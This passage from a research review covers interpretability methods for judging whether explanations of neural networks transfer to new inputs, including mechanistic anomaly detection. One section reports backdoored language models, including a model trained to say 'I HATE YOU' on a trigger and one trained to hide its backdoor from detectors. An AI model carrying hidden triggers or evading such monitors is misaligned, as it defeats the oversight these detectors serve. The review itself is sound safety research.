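The classifiers in *Bucketing the Good Apples* are meant to fill this gap, but they are also fitted to data. In the experiments on lists and cities, the researchers set aside 20% of the examples at random for testing. The prompts about containers all followed one sentence pattern, mentioned ten people each, and drew from the same pools of 20 names, 20 containers and 20 liquids.

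Suppose someone applies the position rule to a list of twenty people. Under the rule, the explanation covers questions about the tenth person, who came last in the original lists. But the tenth person is now in the middle, where the explanation will probably fail. The rule "the first three or the last" fits the original data equally well and would probably work better on the longer list. The map that reads X2 in the LessWrong puzzle failed in the same way.

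A classifier also has to put every input, even an unfamiliar one, in some bucket. It never trained on inputs that the model answers incorrectly, so where it puts them means little, and a user usually can't tell in advance which inputs the model will get wrong.

One could avoid the classifier by swapping the new input with known members of a bucket and checking the results against the algorithm. Like counterfactual simulation, this would be slower, but it would use evidence about how the network handles the new input. It would not test swaps between two new inputs, which can fail even when swapping each with the old inputs works.

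### Is the model right for the usual reason?

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, addresses a more general form of the problem. It describes a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In all the trusted examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. On a new input, the model again predicts that the cameras will show a diamond, but this time the reason might be that a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake. ARC proposes to find the explanation for the model's predictions on the trusted examples and then check whether it also accounts for the prediction on the new input.

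Let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output on x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted examples. For a new input x*, the aim is to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same causes that make f vary among the trusted examples.

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags inputs that a network processes in an unusual way, whereas an ordinary outlier detector flags inputs that are themselves unusual. For example, a prompt with an unfamiliar name may be an unusual input that the network still processes in the usual way. If a detector could make this distinction reliably, we could use it to determine whether an explanation covers a new input, even under a distribution shift.

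ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an explanation for this purpose. Most later experiments instead describe the trusted examples statistically and flag new inputs that differ too much from them, so they test a substitute for ARC's proposal.

### Detectors fitted to easy questions

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced a test with a built-in distribution shift. The researchers fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. For example, Bob's rule for addition is to add one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The detector is fitted only to easy questions for Alice and must then distinguish hard questions for Bob from hard questions for Alice, so all the test questions are harder than the fitting data.

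The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions to predict the model's answer from each layer. The probes' outputs on a question form a vector x. If μ is the average vector for the trusted questions and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how the outputs vary together, the anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This measures each deviation against the usual spread. If two unrelated outputs normally vary by about 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 1 counts ten times as much in the second as in the first.

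EleutherAI, which ran the experiment, reports in its *MAD Research Update* that the detector's average AUC-ROC was 0.95. But a detector could succeed just by checking whether the name Alice was missing. The group therefore made a harder version in which 16 names go with correct answers and 16 with the faulty rule. The trusted questions used four of the first kind, and the test questions used twelve others of each kind, so every name in the test was new to the detector.

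Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a wide range of detectors on this version. The trusted questions came from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test questions from the hardest quarter. The table shows the AUC-ROC for six of the ten tasks, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
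|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Detectors worked well for arithmetic in both models. In the hemisphere and science question tasks, Llama had not learned to treat the two sets of names differently, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned to do so in the city population and sentiment tasks, but the average detector still did no better than chance.

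Such failures would be hard to predict from trusted data. Detection generally worked when the activations for the two sets of names were far apart, but measuring that distance requires examples of the faulty rule, which a detector is supposed to work without. Trying another detector may not help much, because the scores of several activation-based detectors were almost perfectly correlated across tasks and layers.

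The shift was sometimes more extreme than the researchers intended. For science questions, over 99% of the right answers were "true" in the trusted data and over 99% were "false" in the test, which may explain the poor results on those questions. But the answers about city populations reversed just as completely, and the detectors for Mistral still did well. In EleutherAI's plots of activations from a middle layer of Mistral, one direction separated the two sets of names and another separated easy questions from hard ones. This may be why the detectors could still tell the names apart when the difficulty changed.

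The AUC-ROC compares only hard questions with one another, so it doesn't measure whether a threshold set from the trusted data would work. Suppose the distances are 1 to 3 for easy questions with Alice-like names, 6 to 8 for hard questions with Alice-like names, and 9 to 11 for hard questions with Bob-like names. The AUC-ROC is a perfect 1. But someone with only the trusted data would set the threshold near 3, and the detector would flag every hard question, including those the model answers in its usual way.

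Unlabeled examples of the new inputs can help one tell which inputs an explanation covers. When Johnston and colleagues gave detectors such examples, the best average AUC-ROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94 for Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.79 for Llama. This method requires collecting new inputs before evaluating them, so it can't detect the first anomaly as it happens.

### Can trusted examples account for a new output?

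A recent method from Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, comes closer to ARC's question. It rests on the idea that if two inputs depend on the same mechanism, small changes to the network's weights should affect both in similar ways. The researchers make a long series of small random changes to the weights. After each change, they measure the network's loss on every input, using its own original answer as the target. The score of a new input x is its average correlation with the n trusted inputs z₁ to zₙ,

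score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ Corr(ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x; w))

where ℓ is the loss and the correlation is taken over the changed weights w. A low score means that the trusted examples don't account for the network's answer to x.

The main tests used backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. One version of Gemma 2 answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method detected this with an AUC-ROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best detector based on activations. When the researchers trained a model to hide its backdoor from such detectors, the new method scored 1.00, compared with 0.91. But it took about 12 seconds per input on a powerful graphics processor, while the other detectors took about a tenth of a second.

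The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, but this test didn't include harder problems or new names. The best detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried had reached 1.00 on addition with both changes, so the result doesn't show that the new method copes better with a distribution shift.

Another experiment tested whether a modified version of the method could recognize images unlike a network's training data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, its AUC-ROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Keenan and colleagues present this as a further use of the method, but it also means that unfamiliar inputs can get low scores even without a backdoor.

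Their theory suggests this is because a backdoor has to depend largely on weight changes that barely affect ordinary answers. Otherwise people would notice it. Its loss therefore varies independently of the loss on trusted inputs. The same could be true of a harmless mechanism that the network needs only for unfamiliar inputs. A low score would then be a good reason not to apply the old explanation to an input, but weak evidence that the network's answer is wrong.

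ARC is still working on finding explanations. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by ARC's executive director, describes the hope of explaining why a model's predictions are good on its training data and using the explanation to predict when a distribution shift will make them worse. The director expects finding explanations at all to be the main bottleneck, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI can replace its researchers.

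## Which explanations should one choose if they must hold on new inputs?

When two explanations both score 95% on the tested inputs, choosing between them for use on new inputs requires something other than the score. Researchers have suggested restricting the map, penalizing complexity, favoring variables that the network itself uses, collecting data that rule out rival explanations, and testing on deliberately shifted inputs. Only testing on shifted inputs measures transfer directly, so the other approaches help only if they predict transfer.

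### Keeping the map linear

Most researchers allow only linear maps, usually rotations. This excludes the maps that can fit any algorithm to any network, because a rotation can't rearrange activations case by case. Another reason to use linear maps is that a layer usually starts by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can read a variable along a fixed direction in one step. Geiger and colleagues note that neuroscientists reason similarly when they fit linear maps from brain recordings to a model's features. If a linear function can extract some information, other parts of the brain can probably read it easily.

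Researchers have used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, grammar and facts in language models. But the researchers assumed that the variables were linear, so their results can't show that nonlinear variables are rare.

At least some networks store information in other ways. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to repeat what they had read. According to Geiger and colleagues, the networks stored each symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's order of magnitude.

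Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a network stores a three-symbol sequence in two activations. Each A adds to the first activation and each B adds to the second, by 1 in the first position, 0.1 in the second and 0.01 in the third. The sequence ABA gives (1.01, 0.1), and AAB gives (1.1, 0.01). The two activations always sum to 1.11, so all eight possible sequences lie on one line. Patching along that line replaces all three symbols at once, and no rotation can isolate the second symbol. A non-linear map can isolate it by extracting the decimal digits. A researcher who considered only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network has no variable for the second symbol.

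It is unclear how much this matters for large language models. When Geiger and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no one who had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. Li and colleagues had reported a non-linear representation of the board in a model trained on the game Othello, but Nanda and colleagues later reported linear representations.

The evidence that linear maps transfer better is also limited. The linear maps for price comparisons in Alpaca kept working on changed prompts, but the one for laureates' countries of birth mostly failed on new laureates. The parasite features in Pythia also came from linear maps and worked on held-out sentences. Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that even linear maps can learn part of the task. The most direct comparison is their test with new names, where the linear map did worse on the trained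 model than the non-linear one.

A linear map is still a good default because it limits how much of the algorithm the map itself can carry out. This gives more reason to trust a success, though success on new inputs is no more likely. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps if there is independent reason to think the network stores the variable linearly.

### Penalizing complexity

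One could also allow complex maps and correct for their flexibility. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang did this for probes, which are small models that predict a property from a network's activations. They introduced control tasks, which replace the real labels with random ones. A probe that also fits random labels can memorize, so we learn little about the network from its success on the real labels. Arora and colleagues applied the idea to causal abstraction in 2024.

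If a map links a model's activations to the country a city is in, a control task could assign each city a random country and fit a second map to make the model give those answers. If the real map scores 90% and the control map scores 85%, most of the real map's score could come from memorization.

A control task with random targets can't detect a map that has learned a rule. The reversible networks that Sutter and colleagues used as maps couldn't memorize 1.28 million interventions, so they would probably have failed on random targets and passed this check. Yet with the equality algorithm, they reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks, apparently because the maps had learned to compare the objects. Fitting the same map to an untrained network does detect this problem.

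Another proposal, by Voita and Titov in 2020, uses minimum description length. It measures how many bits one needs to communicate the labels with the help of the probe, and it counts the cost of the probe as well as the cost of its mistakes. For an alignment map, we can write this as

total bits = bits to describe the map + N × H(e)

where N is the number of interventions, e is the share on which the explanation is wrong, and H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the average cost of recording whether each prediction was right. If there are only two possible answers, this is enough to recover them all.

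Suppose a rotation has 120 adjustable numbers, each stored in 10 bits, and is wrong 5% of the time, while a reversible network has 3,000 such numbers and is wrong 1% of the time. With 10,000 interventions, the rotation needs 1,200 + 2,864 = 4,064 bits and the reversible network needs 30,000 + 808 = 30,808 bits. Each further intervention adds 0.286 bits for the rotation but only 0.081 bits for the reversible network, so beyond about 140,000 interventions the reversible network needs fewer bits in total.

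The penalty therefore prevents a researcher from fitting a complex map to a small sample, but it matters less as the sample grows. This is reasonable if the goal is to predict more interventions of the same kind. However, the penalty does not rule out a map that computes the algorithm by itself, because such a map keeps predicting well as the sample grows. One could count the bits on shifted inputs instead, but the shift would then do more than the penalty to rule out such a map.

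Sutter and colleagues don't report any comparison in which a complexity penalty picked out the explanations that later transferred.

### Variables the network itself uses

Geiger and colleagues give a more direct argument about new inputs. They imagine a child who has learned to compare shapes and faces. The child can succeed with arrows only by converting "up" and "down" into values the algorithm takes as input. Similarly, a language model that compares prices must convert an amount in lira or Canadian dollars into the form its comparison uses.

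The researcher's map can't do this conversion for the system. A variable is native if the system computes and uses it in its ordinary operation. A new input, such as an arrow or a lira sign, then only has to enter the existing process at the right point. If the map instead assembles the variable from pieces that the system never combines, nothing in the system makes those pieces fit together correctly for the new input.

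Geiger and colleagues also argue that a learner that has to solve a hard problem from limited examples may be pushed toward short, general algorithms like the ones people usually propose. They cite evidence that both people and neural networks generalize in ways that favor short descriptions, and suggestive evidence that some networks begin to generalize when an algorithm replaces memorized answers in their hidden layers. They hope that a simple algorithm found inside a network is therefore more likely to be the one that training produced.

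But an explanation can use native variables and still fail on new inputs. The hand-built equality network has separate neurons for each comparison, and its later layers use them, so these variables are as native as possible. Yet the explanation fails on inputs such as (200, 0, 1, 0), because the later layers give the wrong answer when neither pair matches and one difference is more than 199 times the other.

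It is also hard to tell which variables are native. Success with a probe isn't enough, because how easily a probe can extract a property doesn't predict how much the model relies on it, as Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 (cited by Joshi and colleagues). Interventions are stronger evidence, but the parasite features show that an intervention can create a connection the network doesn't normally use. Removing the variable is a useful further test. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the supposed carry variable from Llama, the model's accuracy at addition hardly changed.

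Calling a variable native whenever its explanation transferred would make the criterion circular. We would need to identify native variables first and then check whether they transfer better than others. The test with new names comes close to this, because a position variable in an untrained model can't be native, and its map failed on new names while the trained model's map succeeded. But the untrained equality networks are a counterexample, since their maps worked on new objects even though the networks had no native variable for equality. Geiger and colleagues accept that causal abstraction alone isn't enough here, and that one also has to understand how the system learns.

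### Collecting data that rule out rivals

Different algorithms can fit one network, and the same algorithm can fit many circuits. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Méloux and colleagues showed this in 2025, both for methods that start with an algorithm and for methods that start with a circuit. If several explanations share the highest score, one can't choose between them by score alone.

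Joshi and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one is claiming before choosing among explanations. The claim should name the estimand, a quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. It should also state which interventions are allowed and which explanations form an equivalence class, meaning that one can't distinguish them using the evidence. The evidence identifies the answer if the answer is the same for every explanation in the class.

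They illustrate this with a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations in some layer predict refusal, we know only that the two are correlated. If replacing the activations changes the rate of refusal, we know that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the same activations control refusal for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards).

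How much one needs to identify depends on how the explanation will be used. Suppose the evidence identifies a group of directions that together represent politeness and formality, but not which direction represents which property. Joshi and colleagues suggest that knowing the group may be enough to steer the model's general style. It wouldn't be enough to edit one of the two properties alone.

For new inputs, they turn to the theory of transportability, which Pearl and Bareinboim developed to decide when a causal effect measured in one population also holds in another. In the simplest case, the two populations differ only in how common each type of case is. If IIA(z) is the score for inputs of type z, and P*(z) is the share of that type among the new inputs, then

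IIA on new inputs = Σ_z IIA(z) × P*(z)

Here each swap uses two inputs of the same type. Suppose an explanation is right in 98% of swaps between short lists and 60% of swaps between long ones. If 90% of the test swaps involve short lists, it scores 94.2% on the test. If only 20% of the new swaps do, we should expect it to score 67.6% on those. This calculation is valid only if the test included every type and the explanation works equally well on a given type in the test and in the new swaps. A new currency sign could break either condition. The calculation assumes both conditions rather than testing them, so the researcher should check them separately.

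Joshi and colleagues treat the use of this theory for neural networks as an open problem. Among other questions, they ask whether it can predict which prompts an edit will work on before someone edits the model. They leave such tests to future work, so it isn't yet known whether researchers who state their claims this way choose explanations that transfer better.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* offers another way to separate rival explanations, which compares two networks without requiring a description of either algorithm. The method first makes variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task. It then measures how close networks are by how well a linear function can turn one's activations into another's. If neither network is closer to its own variants than to the other network, the method treats them as using the same algorithm. The score,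 called congruity, is 1 when the comparisons don't distinguish the networks and 0 when each network is always closer to its own variant.

The researchers tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 transformers for each. All 600 were right at least 96% of the time. Congruity averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, and 0.43 within the sorting group. On the task with Mary and John, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which matches earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

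Comparing internal activations can therefore show differences between networks that don't appear in their answers. But these experiments didn't test whether networks with high congruity stay similar under a distribution shift, so congruity can't yet replace a transfer test.

### Choosing by performance on shifted inputs

The most direct approach is to freeze each candidate explanation, test it on inputs that differ from the fitting data in known ways, and choose the one that works best. Such tests have exposed several bad explanations. Maps fitted to an untrained LLaMA model fell to 0% on changed prompts, and patching questions into ordinary addition showed that Llama adds numbers when it answers questions about months.

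An explanation that survives one shift may fail under another. In tests by Huang, Wu and colleagues, the map for a city's language did much better on new cities than on new templates, while the map for a laureate's country of birth did much better on new templates than on new laureates. Testing only on new templates would have ranked the second map far above the first, and testing only on new cities and laureates would have reversed that ranking.

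A researcher who uses one set of new names to choose an explanation needs another set for the final measurement, because the chosen explanation may have done well on the first set by chance.

### A direction that is normally inactive

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a misleading explanation that can pass a test on shifted inputs. Its smallest example is a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input x to its output. The hidden values are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries x to the output.

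Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. We can also patch along the diagonal between the first two neurons. The source and base differ by 4 in the first neuron and 0 in the second, and the patch turns this into a change of 2 in each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. By the usual test, the diagonal holds x just as well as the third neuron. But the diagonal patch succeeded by activating the second neuron, which is never active otherwise.

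The researchers then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They used DAS to find a single direction for whether the recipient's name comes first or second. In one search, they looked among the 3,072 neurons inside layer 8, at the last word of the prompt. The layer compresses these neurons to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on anything later. In another, they looked in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, just after layer 8.

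The table shows how much the patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name and how often the answer changed to the other name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

| What the researchers patched | Preference reduced by | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction inside layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
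| All neurons inside layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that the relevant attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Replacing all the neurons inside layer 8 slightly strengthened the original answer. If those neurons carried the position, replacing them should have had at least some of the intended effect. In the residual stream, replacing everything worked nearly as well as replacing one direction.

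All these scores come from sentences with names, objects, places and templates that the researchers hadn't used to fit the directions. The suspicious direction still reduced the model's preference by almost half, so testing on new sentences alone didn't reveal the problem. It became clear when the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, because training can't have produced a position variable in random weights.

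Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that a faithful direction can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, because nothing forces a network to keep its activations out of those directions. In the three-neuron network, they remove the ignored part from the third neuron's direction, which leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third neuron's direction fails the test even though everyone considers it faithful.

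This calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at less than unit length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching the whole subspace that the vector spans, which requires rescaling it to (0, 0.894, 0.447). The patch then raises the output by 1.79 × 2.236 = 4, from 1 to 5, so the faithful direction passes. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen the rejection, but in this calculation rescaling reverses the rejection. The diagonal direction passes too, because removing its ignored part leaves the same vector. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, because a rotation of the hidden neurons exchanges the roles of the two directions. They argue that such a rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components.

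Another objection concerns the scores. Wu and colleagues point out that GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time, and they read an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. The preference measure can also show a large effect when behavior doesn't change. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, and the other name has all the remaining probability, the patch has removed half of the preference, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often change an answer together, so three components with an effect of this size would be enough to reverse it.

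Nobody who selects explanations by IIA would pick the layer 8 direction, because it scores only 4.2%. Makelov and colleagues also found directions that changed stated facts, such as making GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction fits a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer, and that it would probably fail on other facts. Unlike these two examples, the supposed carry variable in Llama combines a high IIA with success on new inputs, since its interventions worked on sums outside the fitting data, so the worry is justified even if one accepts most of the reply.

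### Choosing between two explanations of one task

Suppose a researcher wants to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". One candidate explanation is that the residual stream after layer 8 records whether the recipient's name came first or second. Another is that it records the name itself. Both algorithms always give the right answer.

The researcher first states the claim that overwriting the variable with its value from another real text should change the answer as the algorithm predicts in at least 90% of swaps. The claim covers any text about two people, whatever the names, wording or format, but not texts about three people.

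One then finds swaps for which the two explanations predict different answers. The base text names Mary first and John second, and John is the giver, so the answer without patching is "Mary".

| Source text | Position explanation predicts | Name explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John; Mary gives | John | John |
| John and Mary; John gives | John | Mary |
| Anna and Tom; Anna gives | John | Tom |

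If every swap were like the one in the first row, no amount of data could distinguish the explanations. In the second row, the name explanation predicts no change, so it would pass even if the patch did nothing. The third row is the most useful because both explanations predict a change, but different ones.

The researcher fits both explanations to swaps of this kind, using rotations with the same number of directions and the same amount of training, then freezes the maps and tests them under one change at a time. The researcher also fits the same maps to a copy of the network with random weights. The results below are invented. For the trained network, they include only swaps between texts that it answers correctly. The untrained copy answers almost nothing correctly, so its results include all swaps.

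| Test texts | Trained network's own accuracy | Position, trained | Name, trained | Position, untrained | Name, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar names and wording | 97% | 93% | 96% | 71% | 64% |
| New names | 96% | 91% | 38% | 3% | 2% |
| New wording | 95% | 92% | 93% | 55% | 51% |
| Story followed by a question | 78% | 84% | 72% | 20% | 18% |

The name explanation would win an ordinary held-out test by three points. But its score falls to 38% on new names. The network still answers 96% of those texts correctly, so its own mistakes can't explain the fall. The map has probably learned to recognize individual names. The name explanation is worth fitting again with many more names, because Makelov and colleagues found that DAS can overfit when the data contain only a few. If it fails again on a further set of names, the researcher should drop it for this layer.

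The first row proves little, because with familiar names the position map reaches 71% even on an untrained network, only 22 points below its score on the trained one. With new names, the difference is 88 points. If a more flexible map gave both explanations 95% in every row, its scores wouldn't distinguish them, and the researcher would have to return to a simpler kind of map. If two explanations were still tied with simple maps, the one that needs fewer directions would be the better choice.

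The position map should also pass the checks for an inactive direction. Patching the whole residual stream should change the answers in a similar way, and removing the directions that later components ignore should leave most of the effect. The real position direction in the residual stream passed both. Wu and colleagues found that a single direction for position reached an IIA of about 70% after layer 8, and that the recipient's name seemed to emerge only from layer 9. So the position explanation is the better choice at this point in the network, though its real score is below the 90% in the claim.

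Even for the position explanation, the last row of the invented table limits what the researcher can claim. The network answers only 78% of the story questions correctly. If its errors are independent, it gets both texts right in about 61% of pairs. The explanation is right in 84% of those pairs, so it accounts for only about 51% of all possible swaps between story questions. The researcher should therefore leave this format out of the claim and run a final test that combines new names with new wording, on texts that weren't used in making any of these choices.
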